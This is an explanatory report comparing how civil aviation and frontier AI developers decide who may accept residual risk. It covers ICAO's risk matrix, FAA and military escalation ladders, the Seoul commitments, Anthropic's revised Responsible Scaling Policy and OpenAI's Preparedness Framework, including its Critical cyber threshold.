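# Who accepts residual risk in aviation and at AI developers

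## What residual risk is and what accepting it means

Residual risk is the risk that remains in an activity once the chosen precautions are in place. Hardly any activity with a serious hazard can run at zero risk, so someone has to decide that it may go ahead with the risk that is left. This decision is called risk acceptance. In civil aviation, more senior people make the decision as the risk grows, and a new type of aircraft needs a regulator's findings before it carries passengers. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly decide for themselves that their residual risk is acceptable, then publish an account of the decision.

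Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency in which 193 states agree on common rules for international flight. ICAO adopts Standards, which its member states carry into national law, but it does not issue licences or ground aircraft itself. Under *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2016), ICAO's annex on safety management, a state that cannot comply with a Standard has to notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO also publishes guidance. The most relevant here is its *Safety Management Manual* (2018), which defines safety as the state in which the risks of aviation are reduced and controlled "to an acceptable level". Applying that definition requires first settling what level is acceptable and who decides.

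### From hazard to residual risk

A runway is contaminated when it has standing water, slush, snow or ice on it. The slush is a hazard, which is a condition that could cause or contribute to harm. The harm comes through a consequence, such as an overrun, in which a landing aeroplane fails to stop and runs off the far end. ICAO uses this pair as its example because people often confuse hazards with consequences. The same slush could also send an aeroplane off the side of the runway, and an assessor who records "overrun" as the hazard will probably miss that.

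ICAO defines risk as the predicted probability and severity of a hazard's consequences, so assessors score the overrun for both. Severity is the extent of harm one might reasonably expect if the overrun happens. If the aeroplane rolls slowly onto flat grass, the result may be a minor incident, but if it goes down an embankment, many of the people aboard may die. ICAO tells assessors to take the worst foreseeable situation into account. Likelihood is the chance that the overrun happens, and assessors judge it by asking whether similar occurrences have happened before and how much of the operation runs under these conditions. An operator that lands on slush ten times a day has more exposure than one that does so ten times a winter.

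A precaution (ICAO calls it a mitigation, control or defence) lowers one of the two scores or the exposure. The airport can plough the runway. The airline can require a longer stopping margin or land at lower weight. A bed of crushable material beyond the runway's end makes an overrun less deadly, though it doesn't prevent one. The airline can also send the flight elsewhere, which ICAO classes as avoidance and which removes the risk on this runway.

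The residual risk is what remains after these precautions, including any risk they create. Diverted flights, for example, stay in the air longer and crowd another airport in the same bad weather. ICAO asks organisations to consider such unintended consequences alongside the residual risk when they compare precautions, together with cost, practicality and the time each one needs. It also warns that the residual risk may call for further controls, so organisations assess it again before anyone accepts it.

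### ICAO's example matrix

To compare risks, an organisation needs a way to combine likelihood and severity. An example matrix in ICAO's manual gives each risk a number for likelihood, from 1 ("extremely improbable") to 5 ("frequent"), and a letter for severity. A means the aircraft is a total loss or many people die, B means serious injury or major damage to equipment, C means a serious incident or injuries, D means a minor incident, and E means few consequences. Each of the 25 combinations falls in one of three bands.

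| Likelihood | A Catastrophic | B Hazardous | C Major | D Minor | E Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 4 Occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3 Remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2 Improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
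| 1 Extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The organisation must reduce an intolerable risk at once or stop the activity. If the risk is tolerable, it can continue the activity because of the precautions in place, though ICAO adds that this may require a management decision to accept the risk. An acceptable risk needs no further work.

ICAO gives the contaminated runway no score, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose an airline flies to a mountain airport where the runway ends above a steep drop. The worst foreseeable overrun there would destroy the aeroplane, so severity is A. The airline's safety staff judge an overrun on slush to be unlikely but possible, which is a 3. That makes the risk 3A, which is intolerable, so the flights cannot continue as they are. The airline then requires a new runway condition report before every approach,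 adds to the required stopping distance, and forbids landings when the slush is deeper than a set limit. The staff now judge an overrun to be very unlikely, which is a 2. The residual risk is 2A, which is tolerable, and a manager can accept it.

Reducing likelihood alone cannot move the airline's risk into the acceptable band, where nobody has to sign for it. Even 1A, a catastrophe that the assessors find almost inconceivable, is in the tolerable band. To get out of column A, the airline has to make the overrun less severe, perhaps with the crushable bed, and ICAO observes that severity is usually harder to reduce than likelihood. On this matrix, then, an activity that could destroy an aircraft nearly always leaves some risk for a person to accept.

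A code like 2A can look more precise than it is. ICAO prints the tables as examples and tells each organisation to adapt their detail and complexity to its own needs, so a 2A at one airline need not mean the same as a 2A at another. The scores also rest on judgement. In the mountain case, the choice between a 2 and a 3 decides whether the flights go ahead. ICAO's description of a 3 includes "has occurred rarely" and its description of a 2 includes "not known to have occurred". An airline that has never overrun at this airport might write 2 if it looks only at its own records, and 3 if it counts every operator with similar aeroplanes and similar runways. ICAO addresses this partly through procedure. It says assessors should weigh the quality and reliability of their data, and the organisation should record the assumptions behind each score. These steps make the judgement easier to check later,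 but the scores still depend on it.

ICAO sensibly limits the assessment to foreseeable occurrences, meaning those a reasonable person could have expected, because no one can list every conceivable hazard. But passengers are also exposed to failures that nobody thought of. A manager who accepts a 2A accepts the risk as the assessors described it, and the real residual risk may be larger.

These tables come from the manual's fourth edition, which ICAO still offered on its guidance page in June 2026. Belshaw (2026) reports in *Report of the ICAO Safety Management Panel (SMP)* that the fifth edition had been delayed to the first half of 2026 and that a working group of the panel was looking at a new definition of "safety risk". Some of the wording may therefore change.

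### Five acts that are easy to confuse

When people say that someone "approved" a risky activity, they can mean at least five different acts, which differ in who performs them and in what happens after a refusal.

Safety staff, or a group of managers and front-line personnel, assess a risk by identifying the hazard and scoring its consequences. The resulting rating, such as 3A, describes the risk. If the rating is bad, the organisation's criteria call for precautions or a halt, but the assessors may not have the power to order either. ICAO separates assessing from deciding even at the top of an organisation. The highest safety committee includes the accountable executive, usually the chief executive, who answers for the organisation's safety arrangements and cannot delegate that accountability. The safety manager takes part only as an adviser.

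Accepting residual risk means deciding to go ahead with an operation despite that risk. The decision belongs to an acceptance authority, the person or body entitled to make it for a given level of risk. At an airline, this is a manager of suitable rank. A manager who does not accept the risk can send the staff back to look for better precautions, and if there are none, the flights to the mountain airport end. ICAO sets this out as a chart of questions: whether the risk is acceptable, whether the organisation can eliminate it, whether it can mitigate it, and whether the residual risk is acceptable. If the answer to the last question is no, the instruction is "Do not perform operation". Acceptance covers the operation only with the precautions that the assessors assumed, so if the runway reports stop coming, it does not cover landings without them.

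The word "acceptable" causes some confusion. In the matrix, it refers to the lowest band, where the risk is fine as it stands, but the risks a manager has to accept are mostly in the "tolerable" band.

A regulator decides whether a design meets the rules. Before a new aircraft type enters airline service, it goes through type certification, in which the regulator, or someone acting under its delegation, checks the design against published requirements and makes a finding of compliance for each. Suppose one requirement is that the manufacturer establish the distance in which the aeroplane can stop. The regulator finds either that the manufacturer has done so properly or that it has not. If it has not, the manufacturer must change the design or bring better evidence before it can get a type certificate. The finding applies to every aeroplane built to that design, but it does not cover local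 conditions such as slush at one airport on one evening. The official who makes the finding does not decide afresh how much risk is too much, because the people who wrote the requirement settled most of that in advance.

Approving an organisation's safety system means approving a way of working. A safety management system (SMS) is the structure an aviation organisation must have for finding, assessing, controlling and monitoring its safety risks. Under the text in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), which applies from 26 November 2026, an airline must make its SMS acceptable to the state where it has its principal place of business, and an aircraft designer must do the same with the state that has jurisdiction over it. States must also ensure that organisations meet the established requirements before they use the privileges of a certificate. A state can therefore prevent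 an airline from starting to fly by refusing to accept its SMS, and it can take enforcement action if problems appear later.

When a state approves an airline's SMS, it approves the system, not the individual risks that the airline later accepts under it. The inspector has looked at how the airline scores its hazards and who may sign for them, but may never have heard of the mountain airport. ICAO states in a note to the annex that none of its provisions is meant to transfer the operator's responsibilities to the state. It also has states set the conditions under which an organisation with an SMS may resolve certain safety issues internally, to the authority's satisfaction. Airlines may therefore accept a good deal of residual risk themselves, within a system that the state has examined.

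The last of the five is reporting, where the organisation acts and then tells a regulator or the public what it decided and why. Suppose the airline publishes a yearly summary of the hazards it has dealt with, including the slush. A reader who thinks the airline was wrong can object, and a regulator who thinks so may have some other power to use. But the objection alone doesn't bind the airline, and the landings have already taken place. A report gives its reader no part in the decision, though it is still useful because outsiders can hardly challenge a decision they have never heard of.

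### The same words applied to AI

Three of the five acts have obvious counterparts at a frontier AI developer. Its staff assess what a new model could do if it were misused or not properly controlled, someone in the company decides to release it, and the company publishes a report. Many developers have also published a frontier framework, a policy on how the company assesses severe risks and decides whether to proceed. It is much less obvious whether anything in AI corresponds to a regulator's finding on a design or a state's approval of an SMS, so a fair comparison has to look for counterparts in the details of law and company practice.

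The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, such as the risk of serious harm to public health or public security. Any systemic risk that remains after a developer has taken precautions is a residual systemic risk. The Act requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and under the accompanying Code of Practice the developer makes the first judgement of what is acceptable.

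The aviation vocabulary carries over to risks of this kind fairly well, but the scoring may not. Every level of ICAO's likelihood scale except the lowest describes both how probable an event is and how often it has happened. For runway overruns the two descriptions usually agree, because there are decades of landings to count. They can disagree for a harm that no AI model has yet caused, which would fit "not known to have occurred" but might not fit "very unlikely to occur." An assessor who inferred the second from the first would score a possible catastrophe as 2A and call it tolerable only because the technology is new.

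The risks also fall on different people. An overrun mostly endangers the people aboard and those near the runway. A systemic risk extends to members of the public, most of whom have never dealt with the developer, so it matters more whether the developer alone can accept that risk.

This report compares the two fields on three questions: who decides whether to accept the residual risk, whether that decision moves to someone else as the risk rises, and whether anyone outside the organisation can refuse. The answer to the third is mixed even for the slushy runway, because the state can ground the airline but does not ordinarily approve individual landings.

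## How aviation matches the rank of the decision-maker to the level of risk

The airline that flies to the mountain airport has cut its overrun risk to 2A, and a manager now has to accept the remaining risk. Appendix 2 of ICAO's Annex 19 requires the airline, like every organisation with an SMS, to define the "levels of management with authority to make decisions regarding safety risk tolerability". Amendment 2 to the annex keeps this requirement, which also covers aircraft manufacturers, maintenance organisations, air traffic services and airports. Each organisation must write these authorities down and make them known to its staff.

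The annex does not specify the number of levels or which risks belong to each. In its manual, ICAO advises that a manager's authority over risk should match their general authority to make decisions and allocate resources. A junior manager may accept risks up to a certain level and must refer anything above it to someone more senior, a step called escalation. The acceptance authority can be an individual, a post or a committee. The organisation must also define who may agree to a change in the way it works.

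An airline has to decide for itself which managers can accept which risks within ICAO's three bands. The tolerable band alone covers 12 of the 25 codes in the example matrix, including both 5E and 1A. A 5E risk happens frequently but has negligible consequences, while a 1A risk is very rare but could destroy an aircraft. An airline could reasonably let a base manager sign for 5E risks and reserve 1A risks for its director of operations. The airline must also decide whether every tolerable risk needs a signature, since ICAO leaves that open.

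### What the chief executive can hand down

ICAO appears to contradict itself on delegation in the manual. It states that the accountable executive cannot delegate decisions about safety risks, but a few paragraphs later it allows lower managers to make some of them. Taken literally, the first statement would require the accountable executive to decide on even minor risks, such as a loose carpet in the terminal.

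The two passages are consistent because they concern different kinds of decision. ICAO says the executive must keep decisions that shape the whole system, such as ensuring that safety policies are appropriate and that the organisation has the money and people it needs, setting the limits of acceptable risk, and paying for the controls. A manager can decide whether the mountain flights may continue at 2A because that decision concerns one risk and applies limits the executive has already set. ICAO also distinguishes accountability, an obligation that nobody can delegate, from responsibilities, which are functions and activities that people can delegate. So the director of operations may accept the 2A risk, but the chief executive remains accountable for the director having that power and for how well the system works.

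On this reading, the executive can go wrong by accepting a bad risk personally or by setting the limits so loosely that bad risks never reach a senior decision-maker. An executive who lets base managers sign for any tolerable risk may see few difficult cases, but that would be weak evidence that the airline is safe.

ICAO also gives the accountable executive final authority to resolve all safety issues and to stop an operation, which is why it wants the post at the highest level of the organisation. In a group with several companies and certificates, the right person may be hard to identify. ICAO prefers a single accountable executive for all the certificates that one legal entity holds. Where that is impossible, each certificate needs its own executive, with clear lines of accountability between them.

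### One hazard through the ranks

A second hazard at the mountain airport shows the limits of escalation. The descents are often rough, and cabin crew who are still on their feet collecting trays can fall and break bones. Serious injury is a B on the example scale. The airline has had a few such falls over the years and expects more, so the likelihood is a 4. The combined score is 4B, which ICAO uses to illustrate an intolerable risk. Neither the base manager nor the chief executive can accept this risk.

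The base manager tells captains to warn the cabin before a rough descent and the crew to sit down as soon as they hear the warning. The safety staff now judge a serious fall to be unlikely but possible, which makes it a 3B. A 3B is tolerable, and somebody in management may accept it. Suppose this airline lets a base manager accept risks of severity C to E, but only the director of operations may accept a B. Although the base manager thought of the precaution, they have no authority to accept the remaining risk, so they send the assessment to the director.

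Unlike the base manager, the director controls the cabin service budget, and so can end service early on this route and have the crew strapped in before every descent begins. This means one less drink for passengers and some lost sales for the airline. With nobody standing, the safety staff score a serious fall as almost inconceivable. The risk is then rated 1B, which is acceptable without anyone signing for it.

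The overrun cannot get that far while it stays in column A, so the landings go on needing a manager's acceptance.

### Ladders in use

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2015), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, put ICAO's requirement into US law in nearly the same words. Under section 5.23 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that must have a safety management system has to identify the levels of management with authority to decide whether to accept a risk. The section doesn't specify ranks, so two airlines can lawfully send the same risk to managers of different seniority. It was still in force in June 2026, according to *Safety Management Systems* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

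For risks that the agency handles itself, the FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023) sets rules for who may accept a risk when an issue affects more than one of the agency's main branches. Only an associate administrator, an assistant administrator or the chief operating officer of the air traffic organisation may accept a high risk. Managers with responsibility and authority for the issue may accept a medium risk, and each branch makes its own rules for low risks. The FAA generally wants the decision made at the lowest level that has the necessary responsibility and authority.

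The FAA also specifies when a risk counts as accepted, which matters because organisations often live with a risk without ever deciding to. If managers learn of an existing hazard through an assessment and let the operation continue, they have accepted the risk whether or not anyone signs the memo, since the signature only records the acceptance. Otherwise, a manager could avoid accountability by not signing. A planned change, however, cannot go ahead until a manager has signed.

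The policy's table sorts decisions by *initial* risk, which assessors measure by counting only the controls already in place. A team that proposes new controls for a high risk may predict a medium residual risk, but the risk stays high until the controls work. Whoever lets the operation run in the meantime accepts that higher risk. The FAA allows the office in charge to change the decision-maker based on the proposed controls, so the initial risk may not always determine who decides.

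Military procurement in the United States has a ladder with fixed ranks. MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety, supplies the method and sorts risks into high, serious, medium and low. A separate instruction assigned the ranks. Forbes (2016) quotes the version of January 2015, under which somebody of the right rank had to accept each known risk before the system exposed people, equipment or the environment to it:

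- The component acquisition executive, the senior procurement official of a service such as the Air Force, accepted high risks.
- An official at the level of programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepted serious risks.
- The programme manager, who runs a single programme, accepted medium and low risks.

The ranks above come from the 2015 instruction, which the DoD has since cancelled. Instruction 5000.88, on the engineering of defence systems, incorporated the part that contained them and now governs (DoD, 2020).

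Asiello explains that under the military procedure, the user representative had to formally concur before anyone accepted a high or serious risk. ICAO's procedure has no such requirement. The user representative speaks for the commands whose people will operate the system, so a programme executive officer under pressure to deliver an aircraft could not accept a serious risk to its crews without agreement from their side. The representative belongs to the same department, so the sign-off is not external, but it gives a say to an organisation that bears the risk and does not have to meet the programme's schedule.

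The British military ladder resulted from the loss of an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent review and reported in 2009. He severely criticised the aircraft's safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that it was acceptably safe to fly. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed a fire danger that they should have found through careful study. He also found that responsibility for airworthiness had been spread too thinly across a complicated organisation.

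The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and made named officers at three levels, called duty holders, personally responsible for risk to life. A delivery duty holder is typically a station commander, an operating duty holder is a more senior officer in charge of a larger part of the force, and the senior duty holder is usually the head of the service. Each must make sure that risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and must refer a risk upward when it exceeds their own authority or means.

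| Ladder | Lower risks | Intermediate risks | Highest risks | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civil organisations with an SMS | The organisation chooses the rank | The organisation chooses the rank | The organisation chooses the rank | It must identify the levels in its safety policy |
| FAA, for its own cross-branch decisions | Each branch's own rules (low) | Managers with responsibility and authority for the issue (medium) | Associate or assistant administrators, or the air traffic chief operating officer (high) | A planned change needs a signature |
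| US military procurement, 2015 text | Programme manager (medium and low) | Programme executive officer level (serious) | Component acquisition executive (high) | The user representative must concur on serious and high risks |
| UK military aviation | Delivery duty holder | Operating duty holder | Senior duty holder | Risks must be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable |

The scales differ, so the columns do not line up exactly. The FAA classes an outcome as catastrophic if it kills three or more people, or if it destroys a crewed aircraft and kills at least one, while ICAO's example definition is multiple deaths or a destroyed aircraft. More importantly, ICAO lets no one accept an intolerable risk, but the FAA and the US military both name an official who may accept a high one. The FAA also requires mitigation of a high risk, and it recognises in its policy that a newly discovered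 hazard may have to remain in the system while engineers work on a fix, even at a level of risk nobody would have accepted at the outset.

### Does seniority make for better decisions?

Three reasons, not all equally good, might justify sending larger risks to more senior people: they control more money, they are further removed from the daily schedule, and the public can hold them to account.

The argument from money is the strongest and the closest to ICAO's own principle. Accepting a residual risk partly means deciding that further precautions are not worth their cost. A base manager who could never have paid for the crushable bed at the end of the runway has not really made that decision, but the director of operations has, because the director could ask for the bed or drop the route. In the cabin crew case, escalation removed the need for a signature because the next manager up had a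 better precaution available.

Moving a decision to a higher official does not always help, because even the most senior official cannot apply a control that the law does not allow. The FAA acknowledges that, as a regulator, it may be unable to reduce a significant risk to an acceptable level because of the limits of its legal powers, the limits of technology, the cost-benefit tests that its regulations must pass, or a shortage of time and staff. It must then record its reasoning, apply the controls it does have and monitor the risk.

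Distance from schedule pressure is a weaker reason to give the decision to someone senior. A station manager with 180 passengers at the gate and a crew about to run out of duty hours has an obvious motive to call the slush shallow. The director of operations, at headquarters, will feel less pressure over that flight. But senior people have schedules of their own, such as the opening of a route or the delivery of a new aircraft, with more money at stake. In the Nimrod case, for example, Haddon-Cave concluded that years of cuts and reorganisation in the Ministry of Defence had distracted people from airworthiness, and that the pressure came from above.

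ICAO deals with conflicts of interest separately. It tells organisations to avoid conflicts between people's safety responsibilities and their other work, and where possible to choose a safety manager who is not directly involved in delivering the service. One of its examples is competition for funding when the finance manager is also the safety manager. But the safety manager gives advice, and the people who accept risks are mostly those who run the operation. Senior managers are fit to decide because they control money, but that control also gives them a budget to protect. The ladder therefore gives the decision to someone with more options, who may or may not be more impartial.

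Accountability is a good reason to assign greater risks to more senior managers if a particular person makes each decision. The British duty-holder system is the clearest attempt at this, since an officer who is personally responsible for risk to life cannot easily say that a committee decided. ICAO allows a committee to accept risk, which may improve the discussion but can leave nobody feeling that the decision was theirs. Even when one person accepts the risk, accountability comes mostly after the event. It can make a manager more careful, but it does not give them knowledge they lack.

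Senior managers tend to know less about a risk than the staff who escalate it to them. The safety staff know which pilots dislike the approach and how often the runway reports arrive late, while the director sees a briefing or a memo. It therefore makes sense that the FAA prefers decisions to be made at the lowest adequate level and requires detailed documentation. For issues that affect the wider aviation system, the assessment must include the assumptions, the known limitations, the controls that the team considered and any risk that the proposed controls create. With these details, a senior manager can at least question the assessors' judgement instead of approving it on the basis of a rating such as "2A" alone.

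Tying rank to a score also gives people a reason to shade the score. If a B goes to the director and a C stays at the base, a manager who wants to avoid questions from headquarters will prefer a C. This need not involve dishonesty, since the manager can simply resolve each borderline case the convenient way. The FAA limits shading at the bottom of its standard scale by forbidding analysts to use the lowest likelihood category (less than one occurrence in ten billion flight hours) when an analysis rests largely on expert judgement. It also encourages review by people with similar expertise who did not take part in the assessment. Neither measure would stop a manager from choosing a C over a B, so an organisation still has to check whether its scores cluster just below the thresholds for referral to someone more senior.

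Assigning each risk to a manager by its level can also overlook the total risk. If the airline has 30 routes, each with a 3C risk that a different base manager accepts within their authority, no single risk is large enough to reach the director of operations, though together they may matter more than the one 2A risk that did. ICAO addresses this with the highest safety committee, in which the accountable executive and senior managers monitor the organisation's overall safety performance and the effectiveness of its precautions. The committee can identify the combined risk of the 30 routes only if someone adds them up.

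The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance* (2024) includes a separate procedure for disagreements about a risk, even when the risk is not large. The office managing the issue decides whether a disagreement between branches meets the criteria for escalation. If it does, the office submits it to a committee drawn from across the agency, with an executive council above that. This helps a dissenting engineer's branch, because a dispute over whether a risk is medium or high could otherwise stay with the managers who can accept medium risks. But the procedure depends on the office managing the issue to begin escalation, so it helps less when a person's own branch has no objection.

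### Every rank belongs to the same organisation

In a civil SMS, escalation stops at the accountable executive. The base manager, the director and the chief executive all work for the airline, which loses revenue if the mountain flights end. None of them represents the passengers as the user representative represents military crews. If the chief executive accepts a tolerable risk after a sound assessment, a worried safety manager cannot escalate it to anyone of higher rank.

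The state oversees this ladder from outside. It must find each organisation's SMS acceptable, and from 26 November 2026, when Amendment 2 applies, it must also have mechanisms to assess that SMS periodically and monitor the organisation's safety performance. Until now, ICAO has only recommended that states review that performance periodically. An inspector could use such an assessment to ask who signed for the 2A, whether that person had the authority, and whether the runway reports the score depends on are still arriving. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the state can require changes or take enforcement action. Under the note in Annex 19, the operator's responsibilities stay with the operator, so the inspector does not become the person who accepted the risk.

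The FAA draws the same line in its own work. In general, its regulatory branches do not manage risk for individual companies, though they may make an independent assessment to check a company's conclusions. When an FAA employee joins a company's assessment team, the employee must give the company a written disclosure that participation is not endorsement and ask the company to sign an acknowledgment. The employee should not concur with anything the team produces. A company that wants the FAA's agreement has to submit the work for review. Without these precautions, a company could treat the employee's presence as approval, which would in effect make the employee one of the company's decision-makers without the authority that goes with that role.

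Regulations also limit which risks a company's managers can accept. The FAA (2025) has told its employees that a company may not use its own risk acceptance decisions as a substitute for complying with regulations, or to bypass the procedures for exemptions and deviations. If a rule requires a particular stopping margin on a contaminated runway, the chief executive cannot accept the risk of landing with less, even if the safety staff rate that risk as low. The company has to comply or ask the regulator for an exemption, which the regulator can refuse.

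Within the rules, however, the company still decides whether to accept the risk. The mountain airline may meet every requirement and still have a risk rated 2A that another airline would refuse. Its state can find fault with the assessment, the authority of the manager who signed, or the condition of the precautions. If these are all in order, the flights may continue on the airline's own acceptance of the risk, and the passengers are unlikely to know that anyone had to accept it.

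## Risks that no one is allowed to accept

The mountain airline's managers may accept a residual risk of 2A, but none of them could have accepted the slush assessment's initial risk of 3A, because that rating is intolerable. ICAO calls such risks unacceptable "under any circumstances", but the accompanying procedure is less absolute than that wording.

### What "intolerable" rules out

ICAO applies the phrase to risks that "initially" fall in the intolerable band, and in its table of recommended actions it tells the organisation to add controls until the rating comes down to tolerable. ICAO therefore rules out the risk only in its present state, and a manager could accept the same flights to the same airport once the airline had added enough controls.

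People also use "intolerable" in two other ways. Some mean that only the most senior official may accept the risk, while others mean that nobody may ever accept it, whatever precautions are taken. Under ICAO's meaning, flights to the mountain airport can resume once the risk rating falls. If the word only meant that the most senior official had to approve, the chief executive could accept the 3A risk and the flights would never stop. If it meant an outright ban, the airline could never return, even after someone had built the crushable bed.

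The FAA allows the top management of a branch to accept a high risk, but it also requires mitigation. The two rules seem to conflict, because the FAA defines acceptance as authorising an operation without additional mitigation. They are consistent if the official accepts the risk that exists until new controls are in place, or the risk that remains after all available controls have been applied. The FAA evidently expects the second case to occur, since it asks for a monitoring plan when the predicted residual risk is medium or high. Any official can still refuse to accept a high risk.

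The 2015 text of the US military procedure also relied on seniority, with the user representative's agreement as a further check. None of these schemes bans a class of risk outright. The closest equivalent to a ban in aviation is a regulation, but the regulator can grant exemptions.

Each organisation also writes its own criteria for ICAO's limit. An airline that changed its matrix to make 3A tolerable could keep flying to the mountain airport in deep slush, unless the state objected when it examined the airline's SMS. The FAA's bands are harder to adjust to suit one route, because the FAA derived their boundaries from accident data and treats them as a minimum standard. For the commercial matrix, it used only data from scheduled airline operations. A new technology has no comparable record for setting such boundaries.

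### The Seoul commitments

AI developers adopted the word "intolerable" at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They would develop or deploy a model further only if they assessed that its residual risks would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", if no mitigation could keep them there, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's publication of the same title.

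This is ICAO's meaning. The commitment covers development as well as use, so a company might have to stop before it has a product. The text makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But the commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model is below them. The companies also said that their approaches to all the commitments might change, provided they explained the changes publicly.

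The signatories can define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, or other factors such as the safeguards in place. A capability threshold is easier to test than a probability of disaster. But it works differently from ICAO's band, because better precautions can lower a risk without changing what the model could do if those precautions failed.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had made a similar promise before Seoul, in the September 2023 first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the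 original wording, which said the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its safety procedures.

The pledge had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, which are filters that block content such as help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, it activated the stricter set of safeguards that included these classifiers.

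Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of what others do from the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Its main reason is a collective action problem, in which a developer that paused while others continued with weak protections would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

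The company also said in its announcement that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests were not good evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The company added that governments had acted slowly and that some safeguards might be impossible for any company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a US research organisation, which judged that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible". The company says it could have made the higher levels easy to comply with, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

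Of these reasons, only the claim about rivals explains why a developer that cannot make its model safe enough should go on building it. Uncertainty about a threshold doesn't by itself count against pausing, because Anthropic had already been applying the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. A company's inability to achieve the safeguards doesn't support continuing either, since ICAO says to stop when nobody can reduce a risk.

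Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk and its own precautions are weaker. The policy does not require delay if a close competitor has not contained the risk.

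Anthropic may then argue that its models add little to risks that other developers already impose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must explicitly approve the risk report that contains it. The policy has moved from ICAO's meaning of "intolerable" towards the FAA's, because a risk that would once have required a pause can now be referred to a higher level for approval. In version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, but this clarification does not require it to do so.

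The change is hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of the Seoul text, though the signatories allowed for approaches to evolve and Anthropic explained itself publicly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

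Anthropic changed the rule openly and before reaching the levels that worried it most, which is better than quietly ignoring the rule later. But a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the developer, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge because it expected that situation to arise.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of such harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model that poses a new kind of threat with no ready precedent reaches the Critical threshold, which requires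 safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a hardened target. At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

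The halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has *specified* the safeguards. A separate rule requires the safeguards to minimise the risk sufficiently during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do. The framework does not prohibit releasing a Critical model. "Critical" describes the model's capability, so the model remains Critical even if excellent precautions make its residual risk small.

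| Policy | Rule for its most serious risks | Meaning of "intolerable" |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO manual | Reduce the risk or stop | Unacceptable in its present state |
| FAA order | Mitigate; top management may accept | Acceptable only at the highest rank |
| US military procedure, 2015 text | Most senior procurement official may accept, with user concurrence | Acceptable only at the highest rank |
| Seoul commitments | Keep risk below the threshold, or do not develop or deploy | Unacceptable in its present state |
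| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Unacceptable in its present state |
| Anthropic, since version 3.0 | Delay in two situations; otherwise may proceed, with higher approval if the argument depends heavily on rivals | Closer to acceptable only at the highest rank |
| OpenAI framework | Halt at Critical until safeguards are specified; deploy only when they are sufficient | Unacceptable in its present state |

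### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rules in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and the views of experts. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all agentic use of the model.

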